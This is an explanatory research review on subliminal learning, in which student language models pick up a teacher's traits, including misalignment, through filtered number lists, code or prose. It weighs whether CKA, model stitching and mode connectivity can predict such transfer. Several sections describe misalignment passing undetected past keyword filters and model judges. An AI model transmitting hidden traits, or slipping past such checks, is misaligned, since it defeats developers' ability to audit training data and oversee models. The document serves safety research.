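# Representational similarity as a predictor of behavioural trait transfer between AI models

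## How one model's traits reach another, and what a predictor would have to do

Developers of language models often train one model, the *student*, on text written by another, the *teacher*. They usually use this form of distillation as a cheap way to give a small model some of a large model's skill. The student can also acquire the teacher's *traits*. A trait is any measurable disposition of a model, such as a habit of naming one animal as its favourite or a tendency to give harmful advice. Sometimes traits pass through data in which no reader can find them, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. This seems to work best between closely related models, so measuring how similar two networks are might help predict whether a trait will transfer.

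### The original experiment

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In the main experiment, researchers turn an ordinary chat model into a "teacher" by giving it a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, with a prompt telling the teacher that it loves cats, thinks about them all the time and should let that love show in its answers. The researchers then give the teacher a request unrelated to animals, such as to continue the list 378, 232, 489, 550 with more random three-digit numbers. They filter out every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators. The remaining replies, 10,000 in this rerun, are the *carrier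 data*. They use this data to fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same starting model, by training it a little further. They never give the student the cat prompt, but when asked for its favourite animal after fine-tuning, it answers "cat" more often than it did before.

How strongly a trait transfers depends heavily on the training recipe. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat in 3% of its answers when all its weights could change, and in 87% when it was trained through a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that lets each weight matrix change in only one direction. Feng and colleagues also got transfer without adapters once they supplied enough data, in one case a million lists, so Nief and colleagues seem to be wrong in concluding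 from a similar gap that the whole effect is an artefact of such adapters.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, less reliably, in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. In Qwen, a preference for cats, penguins, pandas or phoenixes transferred, but one for kangaroos or leopards did not. Feng and colleagues later transferred the kangaroo preference with a better-tuned recipe, but the leopard preference still did not transfer reliably. In the original study, students trained on number lists, code or step-by-step reasoning from a misaligned teacher also became misaligned, even after the offending content was filtered out.

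A second experiment, described in *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), used a tiny network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had extra outputs that played no part in the teacher's training. The student started from the same *initialization* as the teacher, meaning the same random weights before any training, and learned only to match those extra outputs on images of pure noise. It could then classify digits, although its training included no images of them. Cloud and colleagues also proved that when the student and teacher share an initialization, a small enough training step on any teacher output never moves the student away from the teacher.

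### Hard labels, soft labels and hidden traits

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and then draws one. Hard-label distillation passes on only the drawn tokens, so the student trains on ordinary text. Soft-label distillation passes on the probabilities, which carry much more information. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses a small research model for most of its tests. In that model, soft labels consist of about 50,000 numbers at each position in the text, and substantial transfer took fewer training steps with them than with hard labels.

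In on-policy distillation with soft labels, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with misaligned teachers and harmless prompts. The misalignment still transferred to the student, and more strongly than when the student trained on the teacher's own text. Filtering the text helps little here, because the student wrote it. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as on the content of the data.

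Soft labels can also reveal a trait that the text does not. A teacher with a preference for bears may put some probability on "bear" in a passage about something else, and the student trains on that probability even if the word is never sampled. Tang and colleagues tested this by limiting the training signal to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluding 43 tokens that spell the names of ten animals. Most of the transfer disappeared, though some remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

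A visible trait and a hidden one call for different explanations. If the teacher writes essays in praise of owls, any student that can learn from prose can learn to praise owls, whatever model it was built from, so measuring similarity adds little to the prediction. Number lists are a clear example of a hidden trait's transmission, but even in them nobody has found a simple code in which some number stands for "cat". When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across a teacher's replies, which kept every number but destroyed the order, transfer in GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. Tang and colleagues got more mixed results in smaller models. Numbers drawn at random, at the frequencies the teacher had used, kept 40% to 92% of the effect in one model family and 5% to 36% in another.

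It is much harder to confirm that prose contains no trace of a trait. In *phantom transfer*, a variant by Andrew Draganov and colleagues, a teacher model that is fond of something, such as Catholicism, answers everyday instructions, and a rule-based filter and a language-model judge remove answers that hint at the trait. The trait still transfers between unrelated model families. This would count against any theory based on similarity if the trait were really hidden. Feng and colleagues found that about one row in two hundred contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A newer judge with the same instructions rejected about half of the sampled rows that had such words, against 2% of the others. Students trained on a version filtered by the newer judge named Catholicism about half as often. So a good enough judge could detect at least part of the trait in the text.

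The same doubt applies to other "undetectable" data. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o flagged anything in a dataset that raised one model's rate of naming Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so its failure to flag anything is weak evidence that the data contained nothing detectable.

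### Why ancestry came into it

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through number lists largely required the teacher and student to have the same *base model*, the trained checkpoint from which each is fine-tuned. Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they directly compared students trained on a million lists from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats. A Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a student built on Meta's Llama did so in a few percent, up from none.

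The obvious explanation is that the numbers carry a signal that only a network built much like the teacher can turn back into a preference. If so, similarity between networks should predict transfer. Chauhan and Shah (2026) make the strongest version of this claim in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*. In a small digit network, they moved the teacher's and student's starting points apart and found that one standard measure of similarity had a correlation of 0.98 with the student's accuracy. Brockers and colleagues think the relevant similarity is much narrower and lies in the output layers.

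A working method for predicting trait transfer would help anyone who trains on synthetic data. Models now write and filter training text, label which of two answers is better, and grade the results. Developers cannot find a hidden trait in a dataset and delete it, so the choice of teacher is one of the few controls they have. With a forecast, they could choose a teacher whose quirks are unlikely to take hold in their student. People who use several models to check one another face a related problem. If a judge descends from the same checkpoint as the model it grades, or learned from that model's outputs, the two may share a fault, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

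"Related" can mean several things, however, and the literature does not distinguish them carefully. Two networks can share only an initialization. They can share a checkpoint, and therefore also the initialization and everything learned up to that point. They can share a training corpus but differ in size, so they cannot share an initialization, as with the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open research models. Or one can have been trained on the other's outputs. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a Qwen checkpoint that DeepSeek trained on text from its R1 model, so it arguably belongs to both the Qwen and DeepSeek families.

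Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) write in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that subliminal learning succeeds mainly from "a shared initialization", by which they mean a shared base model. In the digit experiment, the same phrase means identical random starting weights. Separating the effects of the two requires models that differ in only one respect at a time, and even models built for that purpose may not. Tang and colleagues discovered that a released set of Pythia models, supposedly identical except for their initial weights, had the same initial weights too, and they had to retrain two of them. They then found some transfer even between models with no initialization, corpus or architecture in common, though with hard labels it was usually much weaker than within a single model.

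### What a useful forecast would have to do

Three measures of similarity come up often. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) runs the same inputs through both networks and scores from 0 to 1 how similarly their internal activations arrange those inputs. *MIPIC* (2026), a paper on representation learning, describes CKA as comparing pairwise similarities instead of individual coordinates. Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained connector and tests whether the hybrid works. Mode connectivity means that a path exists between two networks' weights along which performance never gets much worse.

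Before testing whether any of these predicts transfer, researchers have to decide what counts as transfer, and "the student gets the teacher's trait" is too simple a definition. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and others on numbers from teachers that hated them. Asked what animal they loved, the first group named a cat 42% of the time and the second 39%, against 8% for the original model. The students had mostly picked up the topic rather than the teacher's attitude to it, although the attitude did make a large difference for the colour crimson. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher told to like emerald can raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald".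 In three quarters of their 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Researchers who check only for the teacher's trait would count many of these cases as failures to transfer.

Similarity also has to be measured before the student trains, because distillation pulls the student towards the teacher, and a high score afterwards may only reflect transfer that has already happened. It is at least possible to forecast transfer from what is available beforehand. Wang and colleagues average a model's activations over the candidate training data, add that average back in while the untrained model answers test questions, and measure how its answers change. For a panda preference, this gave 25.8%, compared with 30.0% after actual training. For Reagan, it gave 22.0%, compared with 98.4% after training, so the method got the direction right but greatly underestimated the size of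 the change.

The measure also needs to be tested on many teacher–student pairs. One Qwen and one Llama differ in almost everything, so almost any theory could explain a gap between them. Transferability estimation, a neighbouring field that tries to predict how well a pretrained model will do on a new task, gives an idea of the scale. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) compares 23 metrics in over 42,000 experiments and requires a good metric to hold up when the data, the task and the architecture change, separately and together. For trait transfer, the pairs should also be tested in both directions, because Tang and colleagues found that swapping teacher and student can greatly change the amount of transfer, while CKA gives the same score either way. The training recipe has to stay fixed as well. Feng and colleagues' 3% and 87% came from the same teacher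 and the same base model, so no measure of how similar the two were at the start could have predicted the difference.

The hardest requirement for a predictor is to outperform a simple rule that predicts transfer whenever two models share a base model. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, show how easily a sophisticated measure can do worse than a simple one. On a standard benchmark for choosing among pretrained image models, they compared well-known metrics with a ranking based on model size and type that stayed the same for every task. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ordering, the fixed ranking averaged 0.91 and the best metric averaged 0.57.

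CKA could also appear to predict transfer across a mixed set of model pairs just by sorting them into families, which anyone could do from the models' names. *Latent-MOPD* (2026), a paper on distilling several teachers into one student, includes CKA scores between a student and six teachers before any distillation. The scores stayed at roughly 0.89 or above in every layer for teachers from the student's own family, but fell to about 0.12 in the middle of the network for the others. The informative comparisons are among pairs that all share a base model, or among pairs none of which do.

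The first group has a problem when the teacher is just the base model with a system prompt, because teacher and student then start with identical weights. Without the prompt, CKA between them is exactly 1 and the path between their weights has zero length, whether the trait is a preference for cats or for leopards. Yet the preference for cats transfers easily and the one for leopards hardly does, so the difference has to be predicted from the trait or the data.

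## What CKA, stitching and mode connectivity measure

Researchers developed CKA, model stitching and mode connectivity on image classifiers, mostly before 2022, to find out whether separately trained networks end up alike. They did not design these measures to detect a trait as small as a preference for cats. The measures can also give completely different results for the same pair of networks, so calling two models "similar" means little without naming the measure used.

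### Centered kernel alignment

To compute CKA, researchers pick a layer in each network, run the same inputs through both and record the activations. This gives two tables of numbers, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The tables can have different numbers of columns, so the networks can differ in width. The researchers subtract each column's average and then calculate

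CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns swapped, so YᵀX has one entry for every pairing of a neuron in one network with a neuron in the other. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula gives linear CKA, the usual version. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed CKA for comparing networks. They also tried a non-linear version and got similar results in most experiments.

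More intuitively, CKA compares two lists, one for each network, of how similar every pair of inputs is, measured by the dot product of their activations. The score is the cosine of the angle between the lists. If both networks represent cats as similar to dogs and very different from trucks, the score is high, even if they use quite different neurons.

Rotating a network's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. Ignoring rotation is useful because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, and reordering them is a kind of rotation. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between two representations once each has at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. They also found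 that networks trained from different initializations have similar largest directions of variation, so the size of a direction seems to be informative.

Large directions dominate the CKA score, so it can miss differences in small ones. Suppose two networks share one activation direction whose squared length, summed over all the inputs, is 100. Each network also has a trait direction of squared length 1, and the two trait directions are orthogonal to each other and to the shared direction. The numerator is then 100² = 10,000. Each factor in the denominator is √(100² + 1²), so their product is 10,001. CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, and it would be exactly 1 if the trait directions matched.

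In this example the trait makes up about 1% of each network's variation but only 0.01% of the score, because the formula squares each direction's squared length. If the trait direction had a squared length of 50, half that of the shared direction, CKA would still be 0.8. Trait-subspace CKA, which uses only the directions that carry the trait, would correctly give 0, but researchers have to find those directions first.

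The choice of inputs matters for the same reason. Activations along a direction that represents cats will hardly vary across a set of algebra problems, so CKA computed on those problems will hardly depend on that direction.

### Whether CKA tracks behaviour

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA by using it to match layers between networks. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random initialization, the fifth layer of one should resemble the fifth layer of the other more than it resembles the eighth. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the test on ten convolutional networks (ResNets) and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the ResNets, CKA identified the right layer 96% of the time, compared with 13% and 19% for two older measures.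 In the transformers, its accuracy was only 35%. Language models are transformers, so the transformer result is probably more relevant here.

A measure can identify the right layer without tracking what the network does. According to Balogh and Jelasity, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt found in 2021 that measures of this kind often miss changes that badly hurt a network's predictions, and can react strongly to changes that don't affect them. On the 2021 benchmarks, CKA consistently did worse than orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. But Procrustes distance scored 19% on the ResNet layers above, so which measure looks best depends on the test.

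*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) cites several criticisms of similarity measures such as CKA for ignoring function, including a study of CKA's reliability by Davari and colleagues.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) cut a trained network in two and rejoined the halves with a linear layer that at first changed nothing. They then trained only that layer to lower the CKA between the activations before and after it while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy stayed essentially the same. When they joined pairs of separately trained ResNets in the ordinary way, CKA at the join averaged 0.92. CKA could therefore be lower across a layer that preserved a network's accuracy than between two separately trained networks.

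CKA can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a large change in behaviour, which is more worrying for anyone interested in traits. Csiszárik and colleagues point to an earlier study of networks that learned several tasks in sequence, where CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically.

### CKA in current language models

*Latent-MOPD* (October 2026) reports CKA scores that are unusually detailed for language models. The researchers compared the student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with its six teachers on 24,568 token positions from the student's own answers to 192 prompts. All seven models have 28 blocks (a transformer's repeated layers), so the researchers could compare the student's block 1 with each teacher's block 1, and so on.

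Three of the teachers are 1.5-billion-parameter models that other developers produced from the student's lineage using reinforcement learning. Their CKA with the student averaged between 0.987 and 0.992 over the first 25 blocks and was lowest at the last block, at 0.886 to 0.930. The other three teachers have 7 billion parameters. Their CKA with the student fell to between 0.116 and 0.124 at block 13, was high again from block 21 to block 27, and ended at 0.536 to 0.635.

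The paper calls the larger teachers "cross-family", which is misleading here because they are all built on Qwen, as the student is. One is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a larger model from the student's series, and developers made the other two by training that model further with reinforcement learning. The value of 0.12 therefore comes from models that differ in size and training history but share much of their lineage. It is not evidence about how a Qwen model compares with a Llama model.

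A few neurons also account for much of the dip. The researchers repeated the comparison after setting the most active 1% of dimensions to zero (15 in the smaller models and 36 in the larger ones). The score at the low point, block 13, rose to between 0.430 and 0.451. For teachers from the student's own family, the score at the last block rose to between 0.948 and 0.976. This reverses the worked example, because a few very large directions that do not match can hide a fair amount of agreement among the rest. Anyone using CKA to forecast transfer would have to choose between scores of 0.12 and 0.44 for these models, and the definition of CKA does not determine which to use.

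The high scores are just as hard to interpret. The mathematics teacher from the student's family answered 56.5% of the problems in a 2024 competition correctly, and the student answered 29.2%. On a set of logic puzzles, the logic teacher scored 52.8% and the student 24.6%. Despite these large differences in behaviour, CKA was around 0.99 through most of the network. It is therefore unlikely to detect a subtler difference, such as a preference for owls.

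### Model stitching

Stitching starts from a practical question: could one network do its job with the other's early layers in place of its own? Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned it into a general way of comparing networks. They take the early layers of network B, the sender, and the late layers of network A, the receiver, and freeze both. Between them they put a small connector and train only that. The score is the stitching penalty:

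penalty = (lowest loss of the hybrid over all allowed connectors) − (loss of A on its own)

If A makes errors on 5% of images by itself and on 8% with B's early layers, the penalty is 3 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means that A is at least as accurate with B's early layers as with its own. A 3-point drop in accuracy is easier to interpret than the difference between CKA scores of 0.8 and 0.9.

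The connector has to be weak, because a more powerful one could learn the task itself and make any two networks look compatible. In image networks it is usually a single linear map applied identically at every position in the picture, and in transformers a linear map applied identically to every token. Bansal and colleagues checked for this problem by using a network with random weights as the sender. The penalty was high, especially when they joined the networks at a late layer. When they also trained the receiver's layers, the test no longer reliably distinguished a trained sender from a random one.

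Separately trained networks were surprisingly interchangeable when joined by weak connectors. Bansal and colleagues joined networks with different random initializations and lost at most about 3 points of accuracy at any layer. They got the same result when one network had learned from labelled images and the other had learned its features without labels. In that case, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer. Csiszárik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with other architectures, and their worst hybrid kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy.

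The penalty depends on which network is the sender, because a connector can discard information but cannot restore what the sender never represented. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, early layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but early layers from the narrow network did not improve the wide one. Early layers trained on 25,000 images also improved a network trained on 10,000. CKA is symmetric, so it can show that two such networks differ but not which has the richer representation.

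Trait transfer runs from teacher to student, so a directional score seems like a better match for it, but it is not obvious which direction to use. In ordinary distillation the student receives only the teacher's outputs, not its activations, so neither hybrid reproduces what happens in training.

### What a trained connector can hide

A low stitching penalty shows that the receiver can produce the right answers from the sender's activations. Bansal and colleagues also took it to show that good networks learn much the same things internally, but later work has made that conclusion hard to defend.

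Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when a late layer of one network fed into a much earlier layer of another, although these layers should be computing quite different things. Balogh and Jelasity then tried an easier test, in which they stitched layers of a single network to one another. Any sensible measure should score a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer. CKA passed every time, while stitching passed 64% of the time in ResNets and 24% in transformers.

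Balogh and Jelasity think the problem comes from training the connector on the task. A connector trained only to produce correct answers can give the receiver activations unlike any it normally gets, as long as they lead to the right output. Direct matching instead fits the connector so that its output is as close as possible to the receiver's own activations on the same input. With direct matching, every layer was most similar to itself. But it is a much stricter test. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it made accuracy collapse at several layers where a task-trained connector worked well.

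Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, challenged the inference that networks which can be stitched together have learned similar rules. They used pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, so that a network could classify them by shape or by colour. They trained some networks to rely on shape and others to rely on colour. When they stitched a colour network into a shape network, the hybrid was more accurate than the shape network alone, so by the usual standard the two were fully compatible even though they had learned entirely different rules.

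The colour network might have passed information about shape through its layers without using it, so Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on grey digits. They then trained and tested the connector on the patches, which contain no information about shape. The hybrid scored 100%, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own digits. They also replaced the sender with random noise arranged in clusters, one per class. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, classified the noise with 97% to 100% accuracy when it entered at the third block or later, but with only about 5% accuracy at the first two. An ImageNet network also worked as the sender for a network that recognises birdsong. When the two were joined just before the final layer, the hybrid classified photographs with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network scored 78% on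 its own task.

The noise and birdsong results are less damaging than they look. In those tests, the connector could learn to match the sender's clusters to the receiver's classes, which works with any well-separated clusters. Smith and colleagues give much the same explanation, and accuracy fell when they made the noise clusters overlap more. Stitching also failed for some pairs. When a network trained on pictures with scrambled textures stood in for the early layers of an ordinary ImageNet network, the hybrid reached 49% accuracy, compared with 76% for the receiver alone. The shape and colour networks are stronger evidence because the researchers followed the standard procedure on a task that both networks could do.

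They are also the closest parallel to a hidden trait. Two language models can answer ordinary questions equally well and have different favourite animals. A connector trained on ordinary text would probably join them with almost no penalty, so a useful test would have to score the trait directly. Almost all the evidence on stitching still comes from image classifiers, and Bansal and colleagues left language for future work.

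Athanasiadis and colleagues have proposed a repair that trains the connector on artificial images. They make each image by adjusting random noise until the sender's activations for it are almost the same as for a real photograph. They train the connector to reproduce the receiver's own responses to these images, then test it on real photographs. If the receiver also responds to each artificial image much as it does to the original photograph, the connector learns a translation that works on real photographs. If the receiver depends on features that the sender discards, its responses to the artificial images don't match its responses to the originals, and the connector learns the wrong translation.

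With this change, networks that use different cues no longer looked misleadingly alike. Networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier, were also less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

Despite these disagreements, CKA and stitching are mathematically related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, bounds the error after stitching. High alignment should therefore mean that stitching works, but stitching can also work when alignment is low. Bansal and colleagues, for example, stitched networks together almost without loss where CKA was as low as 0.35.

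### Mode connectivity and the loss barrier

Mode connectivity concerns the weights themselves. The simplest test draws a straight line between two trained networks. Each point on the line is a new network whose every weight is a mixture of the two original weights, for example 70% of one and 30% of the other. Researchers measure the loss at many points along the way and calculate the barrier:

barrier = (highest loss on the line) − (average of the losses at the two ends)

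Suppose two networks have losses of 0.2 and 0.3, and the loss peaks at 1.45 at the midpoint between them. Their average loss is 0.25, so the barrier is 1.2. Both networks work well, but the network halfway between them has nearly six times their average loss. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) used error rates instead of loss, tested 30 points on each line and treated any barrier below 2 percentage points as zero.

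Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, define a barrier slightly differently. They compare the loss at each point with a weighted average of the losses at the two ends, which allows a higher loss near the worse network. In the example, both definitions give 1.2 at the midpoint. But if the loss climbs in a straight line from 0.2 to 0.3, the formula above gives a barrier of 0.05, while the weighted version gives none.

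Averaging the weights of two networks requires each weight in one to correspond to a weight in the other, so linear mode connectivity can't be measured between a Qwen and a Llama model, or between two sizes of Pythia. CKA and stitching can at least be applied to such pairs.

Even when two networks have identical architectures, their neurons may be paired wrongly. Reshuffling the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, but it moves the weights to different positions. The line between the original and the reshuffled copy can therefore have a high barrier, although CKA between the corresponding layers is 1. For this reason, researchers sometimes look for the best reordering before drawing the line. Lubana and colleagues describe a conjecture, with considerable experimental support, that a suitable reordering removes the barrier between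 networks that ordinary training produces.

Curved paths of roughly constant loss are much easier to find than straight ones. By 2018 several groups had found them between image networks trained from different initializations, and Frankle and colleagues expected them to connect all of their networks too. A test that nearly every pair passes cannot predict which pairs will transfer a trait, so the straight-line test is more useful.

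### Shared initialization and shared checkpoints

Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network with the same random initialization and trained both on the same data in different random orders. For every network except the smallest, the straight line between the trained copies' weights crossed a barrier where error rose to the level of random guessing, so these models were related by initialization but did not end up in the same region of low loss.

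The researchers then trained a single network for a while and split it into two copies. The barrier disappeared if they split the network late enough. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, this took 3% and 1.5% of training. For two larger ones trained on ImageNet, it took 20% and 16%. Copies that split later also had less time to diverge, so the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with a full training run after the split and got indistinguishable results.

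This explains why models fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually have no barrier between them. The region is settled long before a base model is released, and fine-tuning moves the model around within it. Lubana and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Neyshabur and colleagues for the finding that fine-tuning often leaves a network linearly connected to its pretrained starting point.

*Latent-MOPD* provides a rough check of this in current language models, although it was not designed to test for barriers. It averaged the weights of the three 1.5-billion-parameter teachers, which specialise in mathematics, code and logic. A large barrier would have made the merged model score much lower than the teachers, but on all six benchmarks reported for it, it scored above their average or within half a point of it. On the 2024 mathematics competition, for example, the teachers averaged 48.3% and the merged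 model scored 48.1%.

The exception in the experiment by Frankle and colleagues was their smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, which had almost no barrier even when the copies shared only an initialization. They mention an earlier study with the same result for small digit networks trained on separate images. The digit experiments on subliminal learning use similar networks. In such a small network, sharing an initialization may have much the same effect as sharing a checkpoint does in a large one. If so, those experiments support the idea that a common checkpoint matters for language models, but not necessarily that common random weights do.

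### Barriers between different mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues studied what a barrier between two networks reveals about how they work. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 photograph and placed it so that its position indicated the correct class. Networks trained with the boxes relied on the box's position, while networks trained without them relied on the picture. Moving the boxes at random greatly reduced the first group's accuracy but did not affect the second's. The researchers call two networks "mechanistically similar" if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected.

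The researchers easily found curved low-loss paths between the two kinds of network, but no straight ones, even after reordering the neurons. They argue from this and a formal analysis that two networks must rely on different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after reordering.

The condition about reordering is essential because, without it, a high barrier on the straight line between two networks could reflect either different mechanisms or only a different arrangement of neurons. The networks that Bansal and colleagues stitched together so easily had different random initializations, and such networks normally have a high barrier between them.

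A barrier is evidence of different mechanisms, but the absence of a barrier does not prove that the mechanisms are the same. It is still a reason to worry about inherited faults. If a base model relies on a misleading cue, and fine-tuning leaves it in the same linearly connected region, then fine-tuning on clean data may not stop the model relying on it. Lubana and colleagues found that this can happen, and they designed a training method that pushes the network away from its linear connection to the original.

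Linear connectivity adds little to the simple rule that a shared base model predicts trait transfer. Nearly every teacher and student fine-tuned from one base model will be linearly connected, and the test does not apply to pairs with different architectures.

Researchers might learn more by measuring something else along the line. Lubana and colleagues have a stricter version of connectivity, in which the loss must also stay low on altered data, such as photographs with the boxes moved. To test a trait in a similar way, researchers could mix the weights of a base model and a cat-preferring fine-tune in different proportions and ask each mixture for its favourite animal. The loss on ordinary text could stay flat along the whole line while the share of answers naming the cat rose from a few percent to nearly all.

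## What theory predicts about transfer

Unlike CKA, stitching and mode connectivity, the theories of subliminal learning start from how a training step changes a student's weights when the student learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs.

### The shared-initialization theorem

Cloud and colleagues' proof covers a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. Brockers and colleagues give a short version of the argument, as does *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026).

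The teacher and student start with the same weights. Training changes the teacher's weights by D, a list of the changes to every weight, while the student's weights have not changed yet. Both networks then run on the same input, such as a noise image or a request for numbers. The Jacobian, J, is a table of the rates at which each output changes as each weight changes, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. If D is small, the teacher's outputs on this input differ from the student's by about JD.

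The student now trains to close that gap. If its loss is half the squared length of the gap, one step of gradient descent changes its weights by

student's step = η JᵀJD

where η is the learning rate. The inner product of this step with D is positive if the student moves in the teacher's direction and negative if it moves the opposite way:

D · (η JᵀJD) = η ‖JD‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher unless JD is zero, which means that, to a first approximation, the teacher's training did not change its outputs on this input. The argument works for any input, so carrier data unrelated to the trait can still move the student towards the teacher.

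The result also holds when the student trains to match the teacher's full probabilities. When the student trains on text sampled from the teacher, the result holds only on average, because a single token can move the student in the wrong direction. Filtering the text changes that average.

The theorem covers only the student's first step, because that step changes the student's weights and Jacobian. Zhang and Chen point out that the proof doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with D. The proof also assumes that D is small. When Zhang and Chen raised the teacher's learning rate in digit classifiers, so that the teacher moved further, the student's accuracy first rose and then fell. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum effect, since the student will barely move if the teacher's outputs on the carrier data barely changed.

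The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step separately for each weight. This can turn a step towards the teacher into a step away from it. Blank and colleagues nevertheless found subliminal learning in language models with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even when the training loss fell about as low. Tang and colleagues did get transfer without an adaptive optimizer, so Adam is not always necessary.

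The theorem does not cover the best-known experiment either. That experiment used a system prompt, which changes what the teacher writes without changing its weights, so D is zero. To apply the theorem, one has to make an extra assumption, which may well be true, that some small change in the weights would have had the same effect as the prompt.

Finally, the theorem does not show that transfer requires a shared initialization. Cloud and colleagues' negative results with unrelated models encouraged that reading, but Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with nothing in common, which rules it out.

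### From weights to traits

Moving towards the teacher's weights is not the same as acquiring the teacher's trait. Let g be the direction in weight space that raises the trait fastest. The student's first step then changes the trait by about

η (Jg) · (JD)

If the teacher acquired the trait in one small gradient step on that trait, D points along g and this number cannot be negative. Real teachers train for many steps and also change in other ways, so D and g point in different directions, and the student's trait could strengthen or weaken.

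The sign is even less certain when the student did not start from the teacher's weights, as an invented example with two weights shows. The network's output is the first weight times one feature of the input, plus the second weight times another feature. Both weights start at 0. The trait is the value of the first weight, and training has raised it to 1 in the teacher, so D = (1, 0).

On an unrelated carrier input, both features equal 1, so the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is (1, 1). The teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's first step adds 0.1 to each weight. This moves its output towards the teacher's and raises its first weight from 0 to 0.1, so it has gained some of the trait.

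A second student also starts with both weights at 0, but its features on the carrier input are −1 and 1, so its gradient is (−1, 1). It trains towards the same output, and its first step is (−0.1, 0.1). Both students now output 0.2 on the carrier input, so they have learned it equally well. But the second student's first weight has fallen to −0.1, so that student has moved away from the trait.

Suppose the second student's first feature has the opposite sign on every carrier input. Its activations are then a mirror image of the first student's. CKA is unchanged by reflections and rotations, so the two students have a CKA of exactly 1 on the carrier data. Both have features (1, 0) for the trait question, so they differ only in how the carrier data relates to that question. Adding that one question to thousands of carrier inputs would hardly change the score. Transfer depends on how the carrier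 data and the trait question are linked inside the student, and two students can differ in this even when their overall similarity is high.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a formula for how learning the carrier data affects the student's answer to the trait question. The formula multiplies the gradients of that answer by the gradients of the student's outputs on the carrier data. If the product is zero, the answer does not change, however much information about the trait the data contains.

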